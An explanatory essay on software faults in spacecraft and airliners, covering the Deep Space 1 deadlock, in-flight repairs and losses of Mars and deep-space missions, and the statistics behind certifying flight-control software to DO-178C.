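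The Remote Agent team had been just as wary of late changes before the flight. From January 1999, a board of senior members had to approve every bug fix. It rejected 18 of the 66 changes requested, including 6 of the last 10. Each fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of testing, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The board often chose to leave a known bug in place and restrict the scenario to avoid triggering it.

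The estimate that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur relied on the ground tests, which had not revealed it before it occurred in flight. One failure in roughly 320 hours of testing and flight would suggest a 2% chance of another in six hours, while counting only the 20 hours of flight would suggest 26%. A single failure is too little evidence to choose between these figures.

The decision not to install the patch is easier to defend when the possible consequences are compared. The deadlock had not endangered the spacecraft, and controllers could shut the Remote Agent down if it happened again. The team had also tested a procedure for meeting most of the objectives despite a second deadlock. A mistake in the patch might have caused a problem that nobody had prepared for. Some missions have had to repair their software after launch, but this one needed the Remote Agent for only six more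 hours.

The new scenario ran on Friday 21 May without a deadlock, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent. The Remote Agent then stopped its sequence for starting the engine. The error was harmless, and the Remote Agent met the remaining objectives. When Bernard and colleagues reported on the experiment in February 2000, they had still not found out why the message was lost.

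### What the formal analysis covered

That same Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the executive's source code and challenged it to find the bug without help. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between two processes. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The whole subsystem had 10,000 lines, according to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. Other members, who were not told which lines were suspicious, built a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had developed since the first study, translated the model for SPIN, which reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

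The group finished within the weekend, partly because people on both sides had recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that model checking could quickly confirm a suspected timing fault that hundreds of hours of testing had not revealed, but it does not show that SPIN could have found the fault in 10,000 lines unaided.

The 1997 study did not prevent the failure because its purpose was to evaluate the method, and the group lacked the resources to model the whole executive. Programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended, so even a complete analysis in 1997 would have missed it. IBM's practice on the Shuttle of searching for faults similar to a known one would have helped only if someone had repeated the search on the new code.

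The study also did not prove that the 3,000 lines it covered were free of errors, whereas a full proof would aim to show that the code met a stated specification. Havelund and colleagues used their judgement to simplify the program into a model, and did not prove that the model preserved the program's bugs. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, but they acknowledged that the LISP code might contain errors missing from the model.

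Their later Java model shows how a simplification can change a program's behaviour. To limit the number of states, they made its event counter return to 0 after 2. If three events arrived between two checks, the count would appear unchanged, although the real counter would have risen by three. That could produce a false alarm, and a different simplification could hide a real fault. The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "these two counts are equal", and used an automatic prover to work out how each instruction affected those statements.

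Ron Garret, who designed the executive's special-purpose language, described another gap many years later in an interview for CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*. He recalled a formal proof that programs written in this language could not deadlock. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs, but one programmer could not get the behaviour he needed from them and called a lower-level LISP function instead. Garret said his memory of the details was hazy, and some of them conflict with the 1999 reports. For instance, he remembered freeing the stuck program and continuing the run, whereas Nayak and colleagues wrote that the team stopped the run.

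Building a model no longer has to take 12 person-weeks. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents write the models and the properties to check. The agents also record what the real program does when it runs, and correct the model if it does not allow the recorded behaviour. The system found 249 bugs in 48 open-source programs and reproduced all of them in the actual code. But the recorded runs are a sample of what a program can do, so a model that allows all of them may still leave out behaviour that leads to a failure.

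## Spacecraft repaired after launch, and those that could not be

Deep Space 1's controllers could leave a known fault in place because they needed the faulty software for only six more hours. Most spacecraft have to work for years with faults that nobody has found. Gerard Holzmann, who created the SPIN model checker and later worked at JPL, cites an industry rule of thumb that about one defect per thousand lines of code remains after all reviews and tests. Exceptional effort might reduce that to one per ten thousand, but he says nobody knows how to reach zero reliably in a large program.

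The software for the first Moon landing, in 1969, was equivalent to about 7,500 lines of C. Holzmann expected the software for NASA's return to the Moon to have between 5 and 10 million lines. At 7.5 million lines, one remaining defect per 1,000 lines would mean 7,500 defects, and one per 10,000 would mean 750. Most would be harmless, but if 2% were dangerous, as Orr estimated for the Shuttle, there would be 15 dangerous defects even at the lower rate.

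The same rule gives a rough chance that a program has no defects at all. If defects occur independently at an average rate of r per line, a program of N lines has none with probability e^(−rN). With r at one in ten thousand, this gives

- e^(−0.75) ≈ 47% for 7,500 lines
- e^(−750) ≈ 10^(−326) for 7.5 million lines.

The larger program would have a 47% chance of having no defects only if its makers left no more than one per ten million lines, a thousandth of the rate in Holzmann's best case. Real defects cluster and nobody knows the true rate, so the second figure is far too precise. But anyone who launches millions of lines of code should plan for faults in flight.

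### Planning for faults

Holzmann describes the standard approach as preventing defects, detecting them, containing the ones that remain, and recovering when one causes trouble. Engineers must build in the equipment and software for containment and recovery before launch.

A *watchdog timer* is a counter that runs down unless the software keeps resetting it. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer. A spacecraft's automatic checks and responses are called *fault protection*, and they may switch to a backup part or put the spacecraft into *safe mode*. The European Space Agency (ESA), quoted in LBC's *Eight-year mission to Mercury 'on track' despite spacecraft software glitch*, defines safe mode as a protective state in which the spacecraft stops all non-essential activities. The spacecraft typically keeps its solar panels facing the Sun until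 controllers send further commands. Rabie (2026) reported in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time* that NASA's Perseverance rover entered safe mode in November 2026 after both of the radios that link it to Mars orbiters malfunctioned.

Engineers also leave spare memory for new code, often enough for a second complete copy of the software. They may build in a few emergency commands that the hardware can carry out even if the software has failed. They keep a duplicate of the spacecraft's computer on Earth and test patches on it first. Installing new software is still delicate. When engineers upgraded the asteroid probe Hera in July 2026, they had to restart it twice from 140 million kilometres away, with an eight-minute delay on every command (Thompson, 2026, *Rebooting a Spacecraft, 140 Million Kilometres From Home*).

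### Mars Pathfinder's resets

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it started collecting weather data, its computer began to reset itself (Jones, 1997, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*). That December, Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, attributed the resets to a fault in how tasks shared the computer's only processor (Reeves, 1997, *What really happened on Mars?*).

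The operating system always gave the processor to the most important task that was ready to run. Eight times a second, a high-priority task distributed the latest data from the instruments. An even higher-priority task, the scheduler, then set up the next round and checked that the distribution task had finished. The weather task had low priority. It shared a list with the distribution task, and a lock ensured that only one of them could use the list at a time. The resets happened like this:

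1. The weather task takes the lock.
2. Before it can release the lock, several medium-priority tasks become ready, and the operating system runs them instead.
3. The distribution task starts and needs the lock, so it has to wait for the weather task.
4. The weather task cannot release the lock, because the medium-priority tasks are still using the processor.
5. The scheduler starts, finds that the distribution task has not finished, and resets the computer.

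Engineers call this *priority inversion*, because an important task ends up waiting for unrelated, less important ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the weather task needs one more millisecond to release the lock. The distribution task could easily wait that long, but if the medium-priority tasks run for 80 milliseconds first, it will probably miss its deadline, since the whole cycle lasts only 125 milliseconds.

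Each reset cancelled the rest of the day's activities but did not erase data already collected. The team repeated the activities on a duplicate system in the laboratory, using a recording tool they had deliberately left in the flight software. They reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours.

The fix was *priority inheritance*, which Rapita Systems explains as temporarily giving a task that holds a lock the priority of any more important task that requests it. At step 4, the weather task would then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and release the lock almost at once. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, had included this option but left it off by default for speed.

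The team needed to change only one setting, but the change affected every lock of the same kind that the software created afterwards. Wind River analysed the likely side effects, and Reeves's team tested the whole system extensively. The team then sent Pathfinder the differences between the old software and the new, and a program on board checked and applied them. Pathfinder carried two rewritable copies of its software. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) reports that the team always kept one original copy intact to have a clean version to restart from.

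Tests before launch missed the fault because they went only up to the highest data rates the team expected, and the rates on Mars were higher. The team had seen a reset before the landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave priority to the entry and landing software. Reeves defended this choice. The team knew that the computer could recover from resets and had tested several in a row during a simulated descent, whereas a serious fault in the landing software would have destroyed the spacecraft.

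### Spirit's reboot loop

NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars in January 2004 and stopped sending normal data on its 18th Martian day. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson traced the failure to the commercial software that managed the rover's files.

Spirit stored files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The file software kept an index in working memory and rebuilt it each time the computer started. When Spirit deleted a file, the index kept an entry for it, so a directory that had once held 1,000 files but now held 10 would still need 1,000 entries. The index grew during the flight and the first weeks on Mars until it had used up all the free working memory.

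Two wrong settings made this much worse. One let the index grow without limit. The other stopped any task that requested memory when none was left, instead of returning an error. Spirit's health monitor treated any stopped task as a severe fault and restarted the computer. Each restart rebuilt the same huge index, so the next attempt to create a file stopped the task again and caused another restart. Spirit restarted more than 130 times before controllers regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

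The stopped task also held a lock that the computer needed in order to shut down. Spirit therefore stayed on at night and drained its batteries until a separate protective circuit disconnected them.

Other precautions gave the engineers time and information. If a severe fault occurred during start-up, the software waited 15 minutes before restarting, then another 15, then an hour, and controllers could send commands during these gaps. Spirit also kept trying to transmit at scheduled times. Even when no usable data arrived, the timing and speed of a transmission helped the team work out what the rover was doing. On the third day they received live data but no recorded data, which suggested a problem with the flash memory or the software that read it.

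The next morning they sent an emergency command that the hardware could process by itself. It set a marker that the software checked at start-up, which made the software use an empty file system in working memory instead of the one in flash. The computer then started normally. The idea for the command came from Pathfinder, and Reeves and Neilson thought the mission might well have ended without it. The team regained control about 12 hours before Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was due to land.

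The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to set it again each day. They deleted files left over from the flight, then erased the flash memory completely. Spirit resumed its scientific work on its 33rd Martian day and kept working until 2010.

Some of the developers had known that the index could take extra memory, but they never finished investigating how much. Data recorded during one rehearsal showed free memory shrinking, but nobody had analysed it. Reeves and Neilson doubted that anything short of a rehearsal of more than 11 Martian days would have exposed the failure, and the schedule had no room for one.

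In April 2004 the team installed software that removed the entries for deleted files and switched to the emergency file system automatically after repeated restarts. They considered a fixed limit on the index's memory the correct solution but decided against it, because reaching the limit might have triggered untested behaviour, and testing it would have delayed other improvements during the rovers' limited lives.

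### Voyager 1's failed memory chip

Software can sometimes make up for broken hardware. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, although it still received commands. NASA (2024) traced the fault to the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages data for transmission to Earth. In March 2024 engineers sent a command that made the computer transmit a copy of its memory. About 3% of the memory was corrupted, probably because a single chip had failed.

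Nobody could replace the chip, and no other free space was large enough for all its code, so the engineers split the code into sections and put them in different places. A hypothetical block of 100 instructions, for example, might go into gaps of 70 and 40, with an extra instruction at the end of the first part to jump to the second. They also had to correct every reference to the old locations elsewhere in the memory.

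The team began with the code that packages data about Voyager 1's condition, and sent it on 18 April. A signal took about 22½ hours to reach the spacecraft and as long to return. On 20 April the team received readable data on the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months. They then moved the code for the scientific data, and by June all four working instruments were returning usable measurements.

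This kind of repair depends on enough working hardware. In July 2026, LINK, a robotic spacecraft meant to push NASA's Swift telescope into a higher orbit, began to spin out of control. Two of the three motor-driven wheels that turned it had failed, and its thrusters had a separate fault. Engineers recovered partial control and slowed the spin, but NASA gave up trying to move the telescope, as New Atlas' *NASA abandons orbit-boost attempt to rescue Swift space telescope* (2026) reported.

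### Two recent recoveries

ESA's Juice spacecraft, on its way to Jupiter, failed to make contact on 16 July 2025. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025) describes the recovery. Controllers sent commands without knowing whether Juice could receive them, because waiting 14 days for an automatic reset would have delayed preparations for a Venus flyby. After each command they had to wait 22 minutes for any reply. Six attempts to turn an antenna towards Earth failed. After almost 20 hours, a command to switch on the signal amplifier restored contact.

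The amplifier's control software relied on a timer that reset to zero every 16 months. If the software was using the timer when it reset, the amplifier stayed off. Sixteen months is about how long a 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second takes to reset. Even a year of continuous testing could miss such a fault unless someone set the timer forward. Switching on the amplifier restored contact but did not remove the bug, and in August 2025 ESA was still choosing a permanent fix.

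A software fault also interrupted the European-Japanese mission BepiColombo's arrival at Mercury on 21 November 2026. Its thrusters stopped early and it entered safe mode. CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey* (2026) reports that the spacecraft had completed about 77% of the manoeuvre. That was enough for Mercury's gravity to capture it into a 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one. According to ESA's *Latest updates* (2026), the mission's designers had planned the arrival to tolerate unexpected events, and the team adapted the later manoeuvres without adding any.

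A timing mismatch between the guidance software and the thruster controls cut the burn short, according to Head Topics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*, a partly machine-written digest of news reports. It says ESA later put the chance of the fault at one in six. At those odds, 17 independent trials that reproduced the timing would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. The digest adds that ESA had simulated this scenario but the team had not used it in training.

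BepiColombo's engineers first thought of sending a patch. Ignacio Tanco, who heads ESA's operations in the inner Solar System, said they put it off because it would need several levels of checking and a restart of the onboard computer, and the mission's two orbiters were due to separate on 9 December (Crónica, *BepiColombo afronta una fase clave en su misión de exploración de Mercurio*, 2026). The team decided to work around the fault until then and consider a patch afterwards.

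### Losses that left nothing to repair

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a fault in software on Earth. One program gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds and so underestimated each effect by a factor of 4.45. The errors accumulated over the nine-month flight, and the spacecraft passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226, far too deep in the atmosphere to survive. Engineers could have corrected the units at any time during the flight, but although navigators had noticed discrepancies, nobody found the cause in time.

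The Mars Polar Lander disappeared that December. Investigators thought the jolt of its legs unfolding had probably produced a false signal that it had touched down. The software would have stored this signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground, when it began checking for a landing. The lander would then have hit the ground within seconds, long before a radio signal could reach Earth. The cause is uncertain because the lander could not send data during its descent.

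NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, and the cause was similarly uncertain. Controllers had switched off the spacecraft's transmitter while valves opened to pressurise the fuel tanks, because they feared the shock would damage the transmitter's amplifiers. They never heard from the spacecraft again. Investigators found no conclusive evidence for any one explanation, according to The Space Review.

Deep Impact, a comet probe launched in 2005, stopped communicating in August 2013. The likely cause was a clock that counted tenths of a second from the start of 2000. A 32-bit counter can hold 2^32 values, so at ten per second it would run out after about 4,971 days, on 11 August 2013. Controllers had last heard from the probe on 8 August, and concluded that its computers were probably restarting repeatedly, as Spirit's had. Spirit was on the ground, where sunlight still reached its panels each day,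 but Deep Impact had to keep steering to point its panels at the Sun and its antenna at Earth. Without working computers it would have drifted, and controllers did not know which way its antennas faced. NASA ended the mission that September.

### Updates that ended missions

An update can also cause the loss of a working spacecraft. In November 1982, controllers sent new instructions for charging the ageing batteries of the Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars for six years. The update overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and controllers never regained contact.

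In June 2006, after Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for nine years, controllers tried to correct a mismatch between settings in its two computers. They sent the new values to the wrong memory address, which damaged settings for the solar panels and the main antenna. Nobody noticed the error for five months. On 2 November, a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop, and the spacecraft went into safe mode in a position that left one battery in direct sunlight. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off the charge, and both batteries probably ran down within 12 hours. The damaged antenna setting prevented the spacecraft from reporting any of this.

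Some surprises are harmless. When engineers upgraded one of Juice's instruments in August 2026, its backup system came on unexpectedly but worked correctly, according to the Swedish Institute of Space Physics, IRF (2026).

Attempts to fix a fault have also damaged equipment on Earth that sends commands to spacecraft. In September 2025, operators in California accidentally bypassed the safeguards on a 70-metre NASA antenna while trying to find out why it kept stopping. The antenna turned too far, tearing at its cables and flooding the building. NASA (2026) also found that the last mechanical safeguard was already broken and that nobody had tested it adequately for some time.

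### When repair can replace certainty

Engineers can reasonably leave a fault to be found and repaired in flight only if

- the spacecraft survives the first failure
- the failure produces signs that reach Earth
- those signs are enough to work out the cause
- there is time to prepare, test and send a repair
- the repair does not have to pass through the part that failed.

Designers can do a lot about most of these conditions, such as adding transmissions during a descent or a command that works without the main software. They have much less control over time, and its shortage left Pathfinder dependent on the software already on board for its landing. Minutes before the spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere, an unexpected message suggested that it might be running an old version of its software. In an account published by NASA (2013), an engineer recalls that the team had barely ten minutes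 to send a restart command, which would take another eleven to arrive. They could not check which version was running, and an unnecessary restart just before entry could itself have been disastrous.

The conditions must also hold for faults that nobody has yet identified. Engineers can show that a spacecraft survives the failures they simulate, but they cannot list every failure in advance. The recovery software may be faulty too, as Spirit's shutdown procedure was.

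A recovery program can be much smaller than the software it protects. At the lowest defect rate Holzmann gives, a recovery program of 7,500 lines has about an even chance of containing no defects, and it is also far easier to test or prove correct. Holzmann recommends having a simpler, more thoroughly verified module take over when a complex one fails.

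## Airliners certified to a failure rate that no test can confirm

An airliner's flight controls have to work the first time, with people on board, so regulators want evidence before the aircraft enters service. For the most dangerous failures, they set a limit of about one per billion flight hours. No practical amount of testing can confirm a rate that low, and the standard for aircraft software does not require such confirmation.

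### Where the billion hours comes from

US and European rules classify failures of an aircraft's systems by their consequences. A *catastrophic* failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

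Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains how this phrase becomes a number. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 ways of failing catastrophically, there are 100 such failures to prevent. To expect none of them in 10 million hours, each must be rarer than

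1 / (10^7 × 100) = 10^−9 per hour.

European guidance derives the same figure from accident records. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 possible failures gives 10^−9 per hour for each. The limits for the next most severe categories, *hazardous* and *major* failures, are 10^−7 and 10^−5 per hour. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

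Fleets have become much larger than the calculation assumed. The National (2025) reports that about 11,300 Airbus A320-family aircraft are in service. At 3,000 hours a year each, they would fly 34 million hours annually. If each of the 100 failures occurred as often as the limit allows, three or four of these aircraft would suffer a catastrophic failure every year. The actual record is far better, so these failures must be rarer than the limit allows.

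### Butler and Finelli's calculation

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a test would need to run to measure such a rate. In their model, a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is

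P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The program therefore fails once every 1/(Kp) hours on average. If n copies run in parallel, the first failure comes after 1/(nKp) hours on average.

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. The regulators' limit is a one-in-a-billion chance per hour, which is ten times less strict. The table gives the average wait for a single failure in both cases.

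| Copies on test | 10^−9 per 10-hour flight | 10^−9 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140,000 years | 114,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 11,400 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 1,140 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11 years |

One failure is too little evidence to establish a failure rate with any confidence. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10^−9 per hour requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

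They acknowledged that a system that rarely receives input can be tested more quickly. If it receives one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. But a flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

Cheap computing has since weakened the argument that testing would take too long. If a simulator could run a flight-control program 1,000 times faster than real time, 10,000 simulators would get through three billion hours in under two weeks. The harder problem would be matching real use, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) stresses this condition. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, a simulator would need to reproduce sensor faults, electrical disturbances and crew mistakes about as often as they really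 happen, including combinations that nobody has yet seen.

### Extrapolating from the bugs already removed

Developers repair bugs as they test, so the program they deliver should be better than the one they started with. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. The model could save much testing if the curve reached one failure in a billion hours soon enough.

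Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. Testers had removed six bugs from one program, and its probability of failing on an input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008. A reasonable fit was

p ≈ e^(0.236 − 1.415i),

where i is the number of the bug. By this formula, each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of what it was. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the target of 10^−9 per 10-hour flight works out at 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. The program would reach it after 23 repairs.

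A tester has to encounter a bug before anyone can remove it. According to the formula, the 23rd bug would appear about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a curve fitted to a few frequent bugs also describes extremely rare ones.

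Littlewood raises a further problem, which applies even to modest targets. The latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and the program's earlier history contains no information about it. A cautious assessor should therefore treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM analysed problem reports from nine of the company's large software products. He grouped the faults by how long each would take to appear, on average. A fault in the most frequent group appeared about once in 19 months of use, and one in the rarest group about once in 5,000 years. In every product, about a third of the faults belonged to the rarest group.

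Adams's figures, which Littlewood reproduces, show why debugging brings smaller and smaller improvements. In the first product, the most common 2% of faults would cause about two-thirds of all failures, while the rarest third would cause less than 1%. Testers soon find the common faults, and removing them helps a lot, but the remaining faults are hard to find and removing any one of them makes almost no difference. In another program that Littlewood analysed, a nearly twelvefold increase in testing time lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

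A single user could reasonably ignore a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use. But if 10,000 machines run the program continuously, the fault will appear about twice a year across all of them. Airliner manufacturers face this problem because thousands of aircraft fly with the same software.

### What a long run without failure is worth

Even a perfect test record supports only a limited prediction. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed this in 1993 with a short Bayesian argument, which starts from an initial belief and updates it on the evidence. Suppose that an assessor initially considers every failure rate λ equally plausible, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. A program with rate λ would do so with probability e^(−λt₀), so high rates become much less plausible than low ones. Averaging over all the rates, weighted in this way, gives the chance that the program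 will survive another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To reduce the chance of a failure in the next hour to one in a billion, the assessor would have to watch about a billion failure-free hours.

An assessor who started with strong confidence in the program could claim higher reliability after the same test. But that extra confidence would have to come from another source, such as knowledge of how the developers built the program.

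### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers make reliable hardware from less reliable parts by using several at once, and the same approach might work for software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The system runs all the programs together and acts on the majority result.

Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10^−6)^2 = 3 × 10^−12. A system that runs once a second would then have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli point out that this figure depends entirely on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without it, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

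John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and ran every version on the same million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. At that rate, independent failures would have produced no more than about 170 inputs on which two or more versions failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

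Separate programmers tend to make similar mistakes, but Littlewood points out that even if they didn't, their versions would still fail together more often than if the failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every version has a 7% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.07% of inputs, as in the experiment. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on about one input in two million. In this example they fail together on about one in 20,000, 100 times as often, since both fail only on the hard inputs.

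Critics objected that the programmers were inexperienced and that the experiment had not followed the strict development rules that N-version programming requires. They included Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method at the University of California, Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not concluded that separate versions were useless. They also noted that the critics' own experiments had relied on students.

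Other researchers later confirmed that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Experiments also show that voting improves reliability somewhat, though nobody can tell in advance by how much. Using better programmers would not settle whether failures are independent because, as Butler and Finelli explain, an experimenter can measure joint failures only if they are frequent enough to observe. If two excellent programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, just as if the programs failed independently. Experiments can therefore refute independence for mediocre programs but can't establish it for the very reliable ones that aircraft need.

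### What DO-178C asks for

Because of these limits, the aviation industry chose not to set a measurable failure rate for software. The 1992 standard, DO-178B, explains that the available methods of estimating error probabilities did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Its 2012 successor, DO-178C, kept the same basic approach and added supplements on formal methods and other techniques. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept compliance with DO-178C as evidence when they certify an aircraft. They certify only complete aircraft or engines, never software by itself, because unexpected interactions between systems often create dangerous situations.

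The manufacturer first assesses how serious the failure of each function would be, which sets the software's level. Failure of Level A software could be catastrophic, while failure of Level E software would have no effect on safety. The standard lists objectives for each level, such as plans to write, reviews to hold and tests to run. By Rushby's count, DO-178B had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. Some objectives must be carried out by someone outside the development team, and there are more of these at the more critical levels.

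Developers must also show *traceability* by linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can then look for requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

At Level A the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*. They have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that a program should raise the spoilers, panels on the wing that help an aircraft slow down, only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are at idle. Three tests are enough:

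- wheels on the ground, engines at idle: the spoilers rise
- wheels in the air, engines at idle: they stay down
- wheels on the ground, engines not at idle: they stay down.

For a decision with ten conditions, 11 well-chosen tests may be enough, although there are 1,024 possible combinations.

Developers have to derive these tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, this checks the requirements, because the tests will cover every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. If no test based on the requirements can reach some piece of code, that code probably shouldn't be there.

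All of this is evidence about how the developers worked and whether the code meets its requirements, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails. Littlewood notes that there is little data on the reliability of software produced by a given development process, and that even good data would describe an average, from which any particular program could differ.

### Why the method has worked, and why nobody can fully explain it

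When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had attributed no crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Systems that warn pilots about approaching terrain had largely eliminated accidents in which a disoriented crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

This record is hard to explain from the standard alone. Regulators set a maximum failure rate, but the standard requires evidence of correctness, and more of it at higher levels. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour.

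Rushby builds on an answer by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino, which is to estimate the chance that the software is *perfect*. Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. This is a stronger property than meeting the written requirements, because the requirements may be wrong. If P(imperfect) is the chance that the software is not perfect, then

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect).

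Work on correctness reduces the chance that the software is imperfect, and testing puts a limit on the chance that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on tests of how often it fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so their whole case rests on showing that the software is unlikely to be imperfect.

For Level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, the standard would have to leave only about a one-in-a-billion chance that a program is imperfect. Rushby doubts that it does. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, and the programs involved had flown far less than a billion hours. These cases suggest a rate nearer one failure in 10 million hours, or worse. Aircraft are also tested extensively as complete systems, though the standard gives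 no credit for this. If that testing shows that an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000 would be enough to achieve the observed rate.

These are rough estimates, but they help explain the good record. Rushby also lists causes outside the standard. The industry investigates every accident and serious incident and learns from them. New airliners differ little from older ones, and major changes come only every 10 or 20 years. A few experienced companies build most of the systems, and the aircraft manufacturers supervise them closely. The FAA relies on engineers employed by those companies to do much of its checking. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the engineers may know the system far better than an outsider would.

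Nobody has separated the effects of these factors, partly because companies don't publish their internal data. Rushby concludes that the approach seems to work well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why. This matters because some of the favourable conditions are changing. Manufacturers have outsourced more software to companies with less experience of safety work, and flight software has doubled in size about every two years.

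Incident reports show that the method is weakest against bad requirements. Essentially all the flight software failures that Rushby knew of came from these, and none from programming mistakes. To guard against them, Rushby suggests adding a small monitor that checks a few basic safety properties during flight. Like the simple backup modules that Holzmann recommends, such a monitor has a realistic chance of being perfect.

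In an example from Littlewood, a complex safety system fails once in 10,000 demands, and its simple backup has a 99% chance of being perfect. If these two facts are unrelated, both systems fail together on at most one demand in a million, even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Assessors could check the two starting figures, but they could never test the combined figure directly.

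### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), via the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

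The airline traced the movement to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and replaced that computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. ELACs move the control surfaces that tilt the nose up or down and roll the aircraft. According to the BEA notice, the event probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a single bit of memory from 0 to 1 or back. Flipping the first bit of an eight-bit number, for example, can turn 3 into 131. The flip does no permanent damage, so the computer can pass every test afterwards.

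Airbus linked the problem to L104, a recent version of the ELAC software. AeroMorning reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Software that lets one flipped bit move the elevators is faulty, even if a particle flipped the bit, because engineers have known about such flips for decades and have ways of tolerating them.

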